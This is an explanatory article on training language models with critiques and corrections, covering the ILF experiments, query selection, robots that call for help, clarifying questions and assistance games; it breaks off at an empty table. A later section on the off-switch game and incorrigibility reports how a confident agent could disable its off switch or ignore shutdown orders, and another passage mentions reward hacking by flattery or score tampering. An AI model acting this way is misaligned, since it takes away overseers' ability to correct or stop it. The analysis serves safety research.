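Developers leave the critique out of the policy's input during the fifth step, so the policy learns to write the improved answer on its first attempt. They can then collect critiques of the new policy's answers and repeat the process.

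One exercise in the code experiments was to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's program sorted the list and added up the first three numbers, whether or not they were positive. The critic wrote that the program "needs to disregard negatives and 0". The revision added one line to remove those numbers before sorting. Training would then pair the exercise with the revised program.

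### The summarisation experiments

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, first tried this on summaries of Reddit posts. They wrote critiques of 100 summaries themselves. InstructGPT produced 20 revisions of each summary, and a program chose the one closest in meaning to the critique. The researchers then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, on the 100 chosen revisions. Human judges preferred the trained model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a GPT-3 trained on InstructGPT's first summaries, 35% for InstructGPT and 19% for GPT-3 without further training. The test used only 100 posts, so each figure has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points.

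Only the largest model could follow the critiques. When asked to remove particular words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time. The next largest, with about 6.7 billion parameters, succeeded 8.7% of the time.

In a later, larger test, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), the researchers hired experienced annotators to work on 5,000 posts. For each post, one annotator compared two summaries, described the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The researchers could therefore train on comparisons, critiques and human-written examples from the same people. To use the comparisons, they trained a reward model and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries by an InstructGPT model. Data collection and evaluation together cost $40,000.

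| Method, using 5,000 posts | Preferred to the annotators' summaries |
|---|---|
| Training on the annotators' summaries | 35.4% |
| Training on revisions that followed critiques (ILF) | 36.0% |
| Best of 64 InstructGPT summaries, chosen by the reward model | 45.1% |
| Best of 64 from the ILF-trained model, chosen by the reward model | 50.8% |

Critiques and human-written summaries were about equally useful. In a separate evaluation, ILF led by 31.3% to 28.9%, but each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Comparisons did clearly better than critiques, but they required generating 64 summaries for every one shown to a reader. Using critiques and comparisons together gave the best result, which suggests that they taught the system different things.

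Part of the benefit of revision came just from trying again. Judges preferred a revision to the first summary 59.4% of the time when the model had received no critique, and 63.9% when it had. Picking the best of five revisions raised the rate to 69.1%.

The quality of the critiques also seems to have mattered. With 100 of the annotators' critiques, ILF did no better than training on the model's first summaries, and worse than InstructGPT without further training. The researchers' own critiques in 2022 had often said what the summary should include, whereas the annotators' were more varied. With the annotators' critiques, the earlier rule for choosing revisions did no better than a random choice. Using a language model to judge whether a revision followed the feedback worked somewhat better, beating a random choice 56% of the time.

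Repeated rounds gave mixed results. After three rounds of 100 critiques each, a policy trained on each batch in turn was no better than one trained on 300 first-round revisions. Scheurer and colleagues suspected that training on one batch after another had made the model forget what it had learned from earlier batches. When they instead pooled the three batches and trained afresh, as DAgger does, judges preferred the result 55.6% of the time. The same approach with two rounds showed no gain.

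### The code experiments

In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) applied imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) to CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, using 974 beginner Python exercises. The model failed all 30 attempts at about 321 of the exercises, so pass-or-fail scores on those attempts would have given it nothing to learn from. For each exercise, an annotator picked a failing program that looked easy to repair, explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and made the smallest repair that passed the tests. The researchers kept 195 sets, each containing a failing program, an explanation and a repair.

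A model this small could barely use the critiques at first, so Chen and colleagues trained a separate copy to use them, with critiques and repairs for 44 exercises as training data. The copy then revised failing programs for 128 other exercises, making 30 attempts at each. For 61% of these exercises, at least one attempt passed all the tests, which left 78 programs for training the policy. The table shows how often policies trained in different ways solved 100 test exercises on the first attempt.

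| Training data | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Reference solutions supplied with the exercises | 22% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% |
| Revisions based on people's critiques (ILF) | 36% |
| Revisions based on InstructGPT's critiques | 19% or 25%, depending on the prompt |

The reference solutions were correct, but the model assigned a low probability to more of them than it did to the revisions. The revisions were closer to the model's own programs and fixed the bugs it tended to produce. Chen and colleagues think this made them easier to learn from. The content of the critiques also mattered. Before any training, the model repaired 13.8% of programs within ten attempts when given the right critique and 4.0% when given a critique of a different program. InstructGPT's critiques were often irrelevant or wrong, and some contained only praise for the faulty code.

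The policy trained with ILF solved only three more exercises in 100 than the policy trained on human repairs, and the two did equally well when allowed ten attempts. The experiment also had no policy trained on ratings. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), which combines the researchers' work on summaries and code, concludes that critiques are more effective than training on demonstrations alone. This supports using critiques rather than examples of good answers, but it is weaker evidence for preferring critiques to ratings, which did better in the summarisation experiment.

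Those models were from GPT-3's generation, and current models follow critiques far more reliably. Newer methods, such as Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback, also combine critiques with rewards, while ILF uses only imitation learning.

### A Bayesian reading of the method

The researchers describe ILF as a form of Bayesian inference, the standard way of revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The policy's present behaviour is the starting belief, and the evidence is that an answer is good by human standards. Bayes' rule then gives the probabilities that an ideal policy would assign:

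P(answer | good) = P(answer) × P(good | answer) / P(good).

The difficulty is finding good answers to train on. If the policy gets the tax calculation right 1% of the time, it needs 100 attempts on average to produce one correct example. If revisions based on a critique are right half the time, it needs an average of two. In this reading, critiques help the search for better answers. The method alternates between this search and training the policy to imitate the answers it finds, and each round should move the policy closer to the ideal one.

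In practice, Scheurer and colleagues treat every revision as equally likely to have come up and train only on the top-scoring one, so the policy learns a narrower range of answers than Bayes' rule would give. They also point out that earlier work had given the same interpretation of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The Bayesian interpretation therefore applies to both methods and doesn't show that either is safer.

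### Why critiques might be safer

*Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, an essay by the same researchers, gives the safety argument. They worry that a rating doesn't specify why an overseer liked something. Suppose a simulated runner gets a high rating for reaching a goal on the right-hand side of the screen. It may learn to reach the goal, or it may learn only to run to the right, in which case it will go the wrong way if someone moves the goal to the left. An overseer can remove the ambiguity by saying "you should have run to the goal."

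A second part of the argument is that reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highly, which could include flattery or, in an extreme case, tampering with the computer that records the score. ILF instead gives the policy a particular text to imitate, and the critique influences what that text says. The overseer can also criticise intermediate work, such as a line of reasoning or a draft program, before the model goes on. Some alignment researchers also consider ILF safer because it trains the policy to predict good answers rather than using reinforcement learning.

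The essay acknowledges several weaknesses. Whether imitation is safer is still disputed, and a model that predicts text might come to predict what a malicious AI would write. ILF also can't simply replace reward-model training, because it needs a new critique for every answer it revises, while a reward model can score any number of new answers. The researchers had not shown that ILF needs less feedback overall, and it doesn't solve the problem of overseeing work that people can't evaluate.

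Two details of the summarisation study also weaken the argument. First, ILF still uses a machine judge to choose the highest-scoring revision, although choosing among five candidates gives much less opportunity to exploit the judge's errors than a long reinforcement learning run does. Second, ILF moved GPT-3 about twice as far from its original behaviour as training on human summaries did (1.10 against 0.55 on a standard measure), although Scheurer and colleagues had expected the opposite. The experiments measured the quality of summaries and programs, so they don't show whether critiques prevent a model from learning the wrong goal.

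### What each kind of correction demands

Corrections differ in how much they ask of the overseer. For the tax calculation, the main kinds are these:

| Kind | Example | What the overseer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Location | "Step 17 is wrong." | Follow the work as far as the first error |
| Reason | "Step 9 already subtracted this allowance." | Explain the error |
| Instruction | "Leave the allowance out of step 17 and recalculate." | Find a fix that works |
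| Rewrite | Steps 17 to 50, done correctly | Carry out the fix and everything that follows from it |

The more detailed the overseer's correction, the less the model has to work out for itself. A model told only where a mistake is must still find out what is wrong, while a model given a rewrite only has to copy it. Overseers can give as much detail as their knowledge allows, so someone who can see that step 17 is wrong can say so without knowing why. The locations of mistakes can also be used in ordinary reinforcement learning, as in Fine-Grained RLHF, which scores separate parts of an answer.

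Borges and colleagues classify feedback in a similar way, drawing on research on teaching. Feedback can describe how the learner is doing, show the target, or give the next step. They add a fourth type, background information that clarifies the task or a concept, such as what a tax allowance is. Any of these can be more or less detailed, and can address the whole answer or one word of it. They note that studies of language models often don't separate the types, which makes it hard to tell which of them helped.

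Writing a critique is not always much faster than rewriting the text. In the 2023 summarisation study, where summaries were two or three sentences long, annotators took on average 62 seconds to compare two summaries, 183 seconds to write a critique and 196 seconds to write an ideal summary. The saving should be larger for a program, where a repair may involve reading documentation and running tests. Chen and colleagues assumed this, but they report only the combined time and cost of a critique and a repair, which averaged 27 minutes and $23.

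### Do corrections hold a model to its overseer's level?

The objection is right about DAgger. DAgger always trains the learner to copy the expert's action, and it guarantees that the learner will do nearly as well as the expert. If a policy found a better line round the race track, DAgger would train it to return to the expert's line.

A critique sets no such target, so a reader can point out a gap in a proof and leave a model that is better at mathematics to fix it. Chen and colleagues call ILF a weak version of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people would struggle to do or judge themselves.

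The early experiments offer little evidence that critiques help a model outperform its overseers. In the code study, the annotators could and did repair the programs themselves. In summarisation, judges preferred the annotators' summaries to the model's first attempts 83.2% of the time, but preferred the best revisions to those attempts only 69.1% of the time. The final system matched the annotators only with the help of comparisons. Today's models are strong enough for a better test, in which overseers criticise work that they could not have produced.

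Such a test would also have to deal with wrong critiques, such as an order to take back AlphaGo's move 37 would have been. InstructGPT's revisions were often correct even when its critiques were not. ILF for code has some protection because it discards any revision that fails software tests, whatever the critic said. There is no equivalent test for a summary or a research plan, and a judge that rewards revisions for following the critique will favour the ones that adopt the critic's mistake.

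## The view that models should ask for feedback

Feedback on a model's own answers is harder to reuse than labelled photographs, which can train any number of image classifiers, so every new model needs feedback of its own. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 experiments with human comparisons, explained why in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on Arbital. A system that answers questions can choose among a vast number of answers, so a rating of one system's answer is of little use for training another. The system's answers also affect what people type next. For instance, users may explain a system's errors to it in great detail, which people rarely do in recordings of ordinary human conversation.

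Christiano wanted to make this feedback cheaper partly for safety. He thought that training with more human interaction tends to be preferable "from a control perspective", using "AI control" as an older name for alignment. He offered little argument for this in the essay, and his case was mostly practical. Several alignment approaches that interested him need a lot of interaction, and cheaper feedback would help them compete with approaches that need less. One example is training a model to explain its own behaviour. Its explanations might be quite unlike a person's, so people would have to judge the ones it actually gives. The expense already made such research hard to start.

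One of his proposals, the reward model, is now standard practice. Another was to spend human effort on the cases most likely to be informative, instead of on every case or a random sample. He also wanted researchers to try different kinds of feedback and keep whichever worked most efficiently, so the essay is compatible with both ratings and corrections.

### Choosing what to label

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of summaries but can have people compare only 100 of them. In query selection, the developer scores each pair by how much the model would probably learn from a person's choice between the two summaries. The developer then sends the highest-scoring pairs to people, retrains the model on their choices, and scores the remaining pairs again.

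The simplest rule picks the pairs whose outcome the model finds hardest to predict. The usual measure is entropy. If the model gives probability p to the overseer preferring summary A, the entropy of its prediction in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This is 1 bit at 50%, about 0.47 bits at 90% or 10%, and zero when the model is certain.

In the lecture slides *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, Truong distinguishes two possible causes of a 50% prediction. The model may lack knowledge that more labels would supply, or the outcome may be random, as when two summaries are equally good and people pick one on a whim. Entropy is the same in both cases, so a developer who relies on it to choose what to label can waste the labeling budget on random outcomes.

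Another rule is to train several models and pick the pairs on which their predictions disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017 with three reward models. This gives low priority to true toss-ups, because well-trained models should all predict about 50% for them. But the result depends on how the developer measures disagreement. If the developer counts only which summary each model rates as more likely to win, predictions of 51%, 51% and 49% count as a split, although they hardly differ.

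Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, introduced a more precise rule called BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. It estimates how much information a label would provide about which model is right:

expected information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

The table applies the formula to two predictors that the developer trusts equally. The percentages are each predictor's probability that an overseer will prefer summary A.

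| Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 60% | 80% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 50% | 45% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% in both of the top two rows, so the entropy rule ranks them equally. But the overseer's choice between A and B is strong evidence about which predictor to trust if one gives 90% and the other 10%, and no evidence if both give 50%. In the 90% and 10% case, the label makes one predictor nine times as credible as the other, which reduces the developer's uncertainty about which is right by 0.53 bits, from 1 bit to 0.47. The third and fourth rows are an example from Truong, in which the entropy rule would choose the fourth row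 and BALD the third.

The formula also saves computation, because measuring the information gain directly would require refitting the model for each possible answer to each candidate question. Houlsby and colleagues showed how to calculate the same quantity from the current models' predictions. They extended the method to comparisons by treating each pair as a single item to classify. The method chooses one label at a time, since finding the best whole set of labels is usually too hard to compute.

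All of these rules rely on the models' own outputs to show where the models are likely to be wrong. If every predictor gives 99% to a summary that overseers would reject, the pair gets a score near zero and probably never reaches an overseer. This is one reason to test selection rules against random selection.

### Information that changes nothing

A label can also provide information about a person's preferences without improving the model's behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, by Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, criticises choosing questions to learn as much as possible about a reward function's parameters, the numbers that describe what a person values. Many different settings of those numbers lead to the same behaviour. For example, a robot that will only work in a kitchen doesn't need data on how its owner weighs speed against comfort in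 a car, however uncertain its estimate is.

Their alternative is to choose the question whose answer should make the remaining candidate reward functions agree most about behaviour. The developer decides what kind of agreement matters, such as whether the candidates rank a set of actions in the same order. This also helps when people give feedback in one setting and the system works in another. People find it easier to compare two paragraphs than two scientific articles, so a developer could ask about paragraphs but choose the questions that would best settle the candidates' disagreements about articles. In tests with simulated people, a simulated assistive robot and text from Reddit, the method was up to 85% better than information gain at learning rewards that carried over to new settings.

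### Robots that call for help

The same choice between uncertainty and consequences comes up in deciding when a robot should call a person. In DAgger, the expert has to label every situation the learner reaches. It is less work for a person to take over only when necessary, but somebody has to decide when that is. If the person decides, they have to watch the robot the whole time, which becomes impractical with several robots.

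Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot decide, within a budget that the person sets. It works as follows:

1. **Novelty.** Several copies of the policy train on different samples of the person's demonstrations. If they propose very different actions, the situation is probably unfamiliar.
2. **Risk.** Another model estimates the robot's chance of finishing the task from its present position. The lower the chance, the higher the risk.
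3. **Handover.** The robot calls the person if either novelty or risk exceeds a threshold. With a budget of 1% of time steps, each threshold is set so that only the top 1% of the situations visited so far would exceed it.
4. **Return.** The robot resumes control when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below a stricter threshold.

The stricter threshold for returning control makes handovers longer but rarer. This saves effort if switching attention takes a lot of time. Suppose each switch takes the person as long as 20 steps. Ten handovers of 5 steps each then take as long as 10 × (20 + 5) = 250 steps, while two handovers of 25 steps each take as long as 2 × (20 + 25) = 90.

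A model that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations won't ask in ones that are familiar but difficult. In the main simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. It had been trained on 30 demonstrations of this, but a small error in placing the ring still caused failure. The table compares how the policies performed without help after training. The last column gives the average number of actions the person took per successful training attempt.

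| What triggered a handover | Successes in 100 attempts | Human actions per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No handovers, only copying | 24 | – |
| Novelty | 49 | 7.8 |
| Risk | 49 | 35.1 |
| The person's own judgement | 57 | 20.3 |
| Novelty or risk (ThriftyDAgger) | 73 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger collected about twice as many human actions as the method in which the person chose when to step in, so part of its lead may come from having more data. But timing seems to have mattered too, because the risk rule alone also collected many human actions and did worse than letting the person choose. The copying policy also supports this, since it was given extra demonstrations roughly equal to the help the other methods received.

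In a small user study closer to the situation that motivates ThriftyDAgger, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 for the next-best method that let robots call for help. People also found 33 matching pairs of cards instead of 21 and intervened less often. When people had no game to play and instead watched all three robots and chose when to step in, the robots completed 5.1 tasks.

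These handovers combine query selection with a request for help. The person gets the robot out of its immediate difficulty, and their actions become a training example.

### When a question is worth asking

A model should ask for clarification when the value of information exceeds the burden of asking. Suppose a request has two possible readings. Acting on the right one earns 10 points, acting on the wrong one earns nothing, and asking a question subtracts 2 points for the user's time. The answer settles which reading is right, so asking always earns 10 − 2 = 8 points.

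If the model thinks the readings are 70% and 30% likely, acting on the more likely one earns 7 points on average. The value of information is 10 − 7 = 3 points, which is more than the 2-point penalty for asking, so asking is better and earns 8 points. At 90% and 10%, acting is better because it earns an average of 9 points, while asking still earns 8. The two options are equal when the more likely reading has a probability of 80%.

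That threshold depends on the stakes and on how reliable the user's answers are. If a wrong guess deletes the user's files and loses 20 points, acting at 90% earns only 9 − 2 = 7 points on average, so the model should ask. If the user's answers are right only 80% of the time, asking in the 70/30 case earns 8 − 2 = 6 points on average, so the model does better acting on its own guess.

The user might also be able to correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose a correction subtracts 2 points, the same as answering a question, and the first attempt does no harm. In the 70/30 case, acting then earns 10 points with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, an average of 9.4, which is more than asking earns. Acting does better because the user only has to step in when the guess is wrong, instead of answering a question every time. This favours showing a draft over asking first, as long as the model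 can make the draft with little effort and undo it safely.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into an assistant called REVOIR. A language model lists possible readings of the request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then drafts several questions, simulates how a user with each reading would reply, and estimates how good the best action would be after each reply. REVOIR asks only if the best question, after subtracting penalties for asking, scores higher than acting immediately. When the user can correct mistakes, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting.

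On ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that selected questions by information gain was about as accurate as standard REVOIR. But both this version and a method that asked until its uncertainty was low enough needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as standard REVOIR. When simulated users could correct wrong answers, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found with one small model that REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections, while the other methods increased it.

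REVOIR also did well on simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat a policy of always asking by about 6 points. The main weakness is that the users were language models with a fixed intention, whereas real people may not know what they want until they see an attempt. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only because it prepares for the next.

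### Training a model to ask

REVOIR makes its calculation while the assistant is working, without any training. A model that had already learned to ask good questions would need less computation at the time of use. But ordinary training with ratings may discourage asking. Annotators usually see a conversation and rank possible next replies. They can prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a question, especially if they happen to share the guess. *AssistanceZero* (2025) makes the same criticism, and adds that rewarding single replies also discourages a model from hedging.

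One remedy is to judge a question by what it makes possible. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to draw out users' preferences on everyday tasks, such as preparing for a job interview. One round of training works like this:

1. GPT-4 reads a task and a description of an invented user, and writes an ideal personalised answer.
2. The model in training sees only the task. It holds ten conversations, of up to three questions each, with another model that plays the user.
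3. For each conversation, the original model calculates how likely it would be to write GPT-4's answer after reading the exchange.
4. Training keeps the conversation that makes that answer likeliest, and teaches the model to ask the same questions and then give its own final answer.

Suppose someone wants a pasta recipe, and GPT-4's ideal answer is vegetarian because the invented user doesn't eat meat. Asking about diet makes the model much more likely to produce that recipe, while asking about kitchen size probably doesn't, so the model can be trained without labels for which questions are good.

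After two rounds, the trained model's answers were judged by GPT-4 to be better than the original model's on 72% of tasks. When other models played the user, the win rate was 65% with one and at most 62% with another, so some of the questioning style was probably specific to the simulated user from training. The method may not need a stronger model to write the ideal answers. In an exploratory test with Llama 3, the win rate was 65% when the same model filled every role and 66% when GPT-4 wrote the ideal answers.

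When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model only on questions in the last step, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking. When they trained it to copy GPT-4's answers, it learned to state facts about users that nobody had told it, because GPT-4 had seen the full description. Training on the model's own answers avoided both problems. But the researchers set the lengths of the conversations, so the model learned which questions to ask and had little chance to learn when a question was unnecessary.

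Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, compared clarifying questions with direct answers. They used factual questions for which several annotators had recorded different correct answers, often because they understood the question differently. For each factual question, a model proposed several clarifying questions and one direct answer. For each recorded answer, a simulated user replied to each clarifying question, and the model then gave that user a final answer. The score was the share of users who got the answer they expected.

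For example, four people might ask who won the football championship, two meaning soccer and two meaning American football. A direct answer about soccer satisfies half of them and scores 0.5. Asking which sport they mean can satisfy all four and score 1. If all four meant soccer, both responses would score 1, and the direct answer would be preferred. Training with direct preference optimization then made the higher-scoring response more likely.

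The table gives results for three small models. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of expected answers that the system found with the share of its answers that were expected.

| Behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
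| Always asks, then trained on the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Judging the model's clarifying questions by the final answers they led to scored 4 to 6 points higher than using an ordinary reward model. That reward model had been trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, so the result supports the criticism of rating replies in isolation. But asking also helped on questions with only one correct answer, where there was little to clarify; Llama 3's score on these rose from 31.2 to 42.9. The simulated users were given the answer they were supposed to want. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still have included hints.

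Learning when to ask was harder. The Llama 2 model that could choose whether to ask answered 44% of questions directly, but its F1 score was only 0.9 points higher than if those questions had been picked at random. Its decisions matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% expected by chance. It did better at recognising questions it could answer correctly without help (61.9% against 55.4%). This may be the more useful skill, since a clarifying question is wasted if the model can't use the reply.

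Under the tie-breaking rule, a question's only disadvantage is that it loses ties. If it benefits one user in a hundred, it wins, and the other 99 have to answer it. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent approach that penalises each turn. A simulated shopper might begin with "I need something to keep him busy", and the model must work out which product the shopper wants. After each turn the model ranks 15 candidates. Its final score is 1.5 times the normalised rank of the right one, minus 0.02 for each turn. Moving the right candidate from second place to first adds about 0.11, which outweighs the penalty for five extra turns but not six. Training on this kind of score, with different weights, improved a 9-billion-parameter model, though it still identified users' intentions less well than people did.

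### Why an uncertain agent would consult people

Training can reward a model for asking questions, but some researchers hope to design agents that consult people because doing so helps them achieve their goal. They use a framework called an assistance game, in which a person and an AI agent both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. *AssistanceZero* points out that the agent's success depends on the person's real goal instead of on a rating, so the agent has no incentive to deceive a rater. REVOIR is based on the same framework.

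Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a simple case in which a robot has a plan that may be good or bad for a person. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Suppose a good plan is worth 10 points to the person, a bad one is worth −10, and switching off is worth zero. The table gives the expected result of acting and of waiting. In the last column, the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

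| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Propose it to a person who never errs | Propose it to a person who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

When the robot is 60% confident in its plan, waiting is clearly better, because the person will stop the plan if it is bad. This is another example of the value of information, since the robot learns from the person's decision. If the person never errs, the robot can't do worse by consulting them, though the benefit shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes certain. If the person sometimes errs, a sufficiently confident robot does better, by its own estimate, if it goes ahead or even disables the switch.

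Often that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But the calculation uses the robot's confidence whether or not that confidence is justified. A robot that is 99% sure of a disastrous plan makes the same choice as one that is 99% sure of a good plan, so it loses its reason to consult people when they most need to stop it.

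Mistakes in the agent's design can produce this false confidence. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs scenarios in which an agent has no incentive to follow shutdown commands because of errors in the set of possible goals it was given. Suppose programmers give an assistant only two hypotheses, that its principal wants low costs or that its principal wants fast delivery, when the principal mostly cares about safety. No amount of evidence will lead the assistant to the right goal, and the principal's choices may make it almost certain of a wrong one. It will then treat an order to stop as a mistake by the principal.

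An agent could also become confident without consulting anyone. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what a person wants only from that person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself. Defenders can reply that an agent that has learned its principal's goals no longer needs supervision. But people would need to know that it had learned them correctly, and the agent's confidence is poor evidence of that.

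Making the agent permanently doubtful isn't a good solution either. An assistant that is unsure what every request means has a strong incentive to ask, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that it would be too inefficient to be useful. In the 2016 simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra doubt reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when a person is imperfectly rational, a robot that estimates their preferences from what they communicate will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper therefore warns against building such systems with machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty.

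The assistance-game argument depends on the agent having well-calibrated uncertainty over a set of goals that includes the right one. Carey argues for systems that would obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works correctly, even if the agent's beliefs about its goals are wrong. Simple ways of adding such a guarantee have their own problems.

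## Does a correction teach more than a rating?

A fair test would give two groups of overseers the same amount of time. One group would rate a model's answers and the other would correct them. Researchers would then train a copy of the model on each set of feedback. Hardly anyone has run this test. Most researchers instead hold the number of attempts or training steps equal, and take corrections from a machine judge or error messages. Their results show how much a model can learn from a correction, but not whether writing one is a better use of a person's time than rating answers.

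### Six minutes of an annotator's time

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a fair test. It trained a small language model to answer questions in several sentences, using passages supplied with each question. Workers marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unsupported statements, and missing information in one answer to each question. The same group also compared four answers to each question, two at a time. Each task took about six minutes per question, while writing a good answer takes about 15.

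The researchers used the comparisons to train an ordinary reward model. They used the marks to train three others. One scored each phrase for relevance, another scored each sentence for accuracy, and the third scored the whole answer for completeness. Reinforcement learning with these three scores is called Fine-Grained RLHF.

On 200 test questions, annotators preferred the model trained on marks 30.5% of the time and the model trained on comparisons 24.5% of the time, with ties on the rest. That gap, 61 wins against 49, could easily be due to chance. The gap was clearer for completeness, where annotators preferred the model trained on marks 19.5% of the time and the other model 9.5%. The model trained on marks also made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant text. This may be partly because people agree more about specific faults than about overall quality. The reward model for completeness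 predicted the workers' judgements on 70.9% of pairs, while the one for overall preference predicted 57.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

These times were equal because the answers were long, so comparing four of them took a lot of reading. Summaries of two or three sentences are quicker to compare than to critique. At the average speeds in the 2023 summarisation study by Scheurer and colleagues, 5,000 critiques take about 254 hours and 5,000 comparisons take 86, and the comparisons still gave the better result.

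In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues tested the value of locating a fault by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write less toxic text. An existing toxicity classifier scored the output. One version of the model received a single score for the whole text, and the other received a score after each sentence, based on how much that sentence had changed the toxicity. The usual measure of toxicity, which averages the worst of four outputs for each prompt, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with the sentence scores. Both versions used the same classifier, so the larger drop came from telling the model which sentence was at fault.

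### Moving a revision into the first attempt

Newer methods have produced much larger gains, nearly all with feedback from machines. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* studies a setting called Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback (RLTF), in which a model receives critiques during training but not when people use it. In the experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters answered a question, a judge model with 235 billion parameters wrote a critique, and the smaller model tried again.

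Multi-turn training treats each such exchange as a single long task and rewards both attempts. It improved the second attempts, but on most tasks the first attempts were about as good as those of a model trained without critiques.

This happens because a language model's output depends on the text before it. The second attempt comes after the question, the first attempt and the critique, so rewarding it makes a good answer more likely after all three. Nothing in the training makes that answer more likely after the question alone. The model learns to follow critiques well, which doesn't help a user who asks a question once and wants a good answer.

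RLTF's first method, self-distillation, changes what the model is trained to do with its revisions:

1. The policy answers a question several times, and the judge criticises each answer.
2. The policy revises each answer with the critique in view.
3. A program or machine judge scores the first attempts and the revisions.
4. Training treats each revision as a response to the question alone, and makes it more or less likely depending on its score.

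The weight of each revision in step 4 is its score minus the average score of the *first* attempts. Suppose one of four first attempts is right, so their average is 0.25, and all four revisions are right after critique. If training subtracted the revisions' own average, as GRPO normally would, every weight would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the policy would learn nothing from them. Subtracting the first attempts' average gives each revision a weight of +0.75. A revision that was still wrong would get −0.25, so the policy would also learn from failures. Imitation learning from language feedback has no negative weights, and in the RLTF experiments, copying only the correct revisions worked less well.

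The policy wrote these revisions with the help of a critique it will not have later, so training on them directly gives a slightly biased estimate. The standard remedy is to multiply each revision's weight by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. But that ratio is a product over every token. If each of 200 tokens is just 5% less likely without the critique, the ratio is 0.95^200, or about 0.00004, and the revision hardly counts. Other revisions can get very large ratios, which make training unstable. The researchers found that leaving out the ratio worked better, despite the bias.

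### Learning to predict the critique

The second RLTF method adds an extra task to multi-turn training. The policy reads the question and its own first attempt, and learns to predict the judge's critique word for word. The penalty is the same as in pretraining:

−log P(critique | question, attempt).

The researchers propose an explanation for why predicting criticism should improve a model's answers. A model that rarely succeeds learns little from rewards. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, it needs on the order of 100 attempts to estimate reliably even one direction in which to change. A critique of each failure gives it something to learn every time. The same weights produce the answers and the predicted critiques, so learning to recognise a mistake can also help the model avoid one. The mathematical version of this argument covers only a simplified model early in training.

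The table shows how often the first attempt was right after training. "Ordinary GRPO" never used critiques.

| Task | Ordinary GRPO | Multi-turn GRPO | Self-distillation | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
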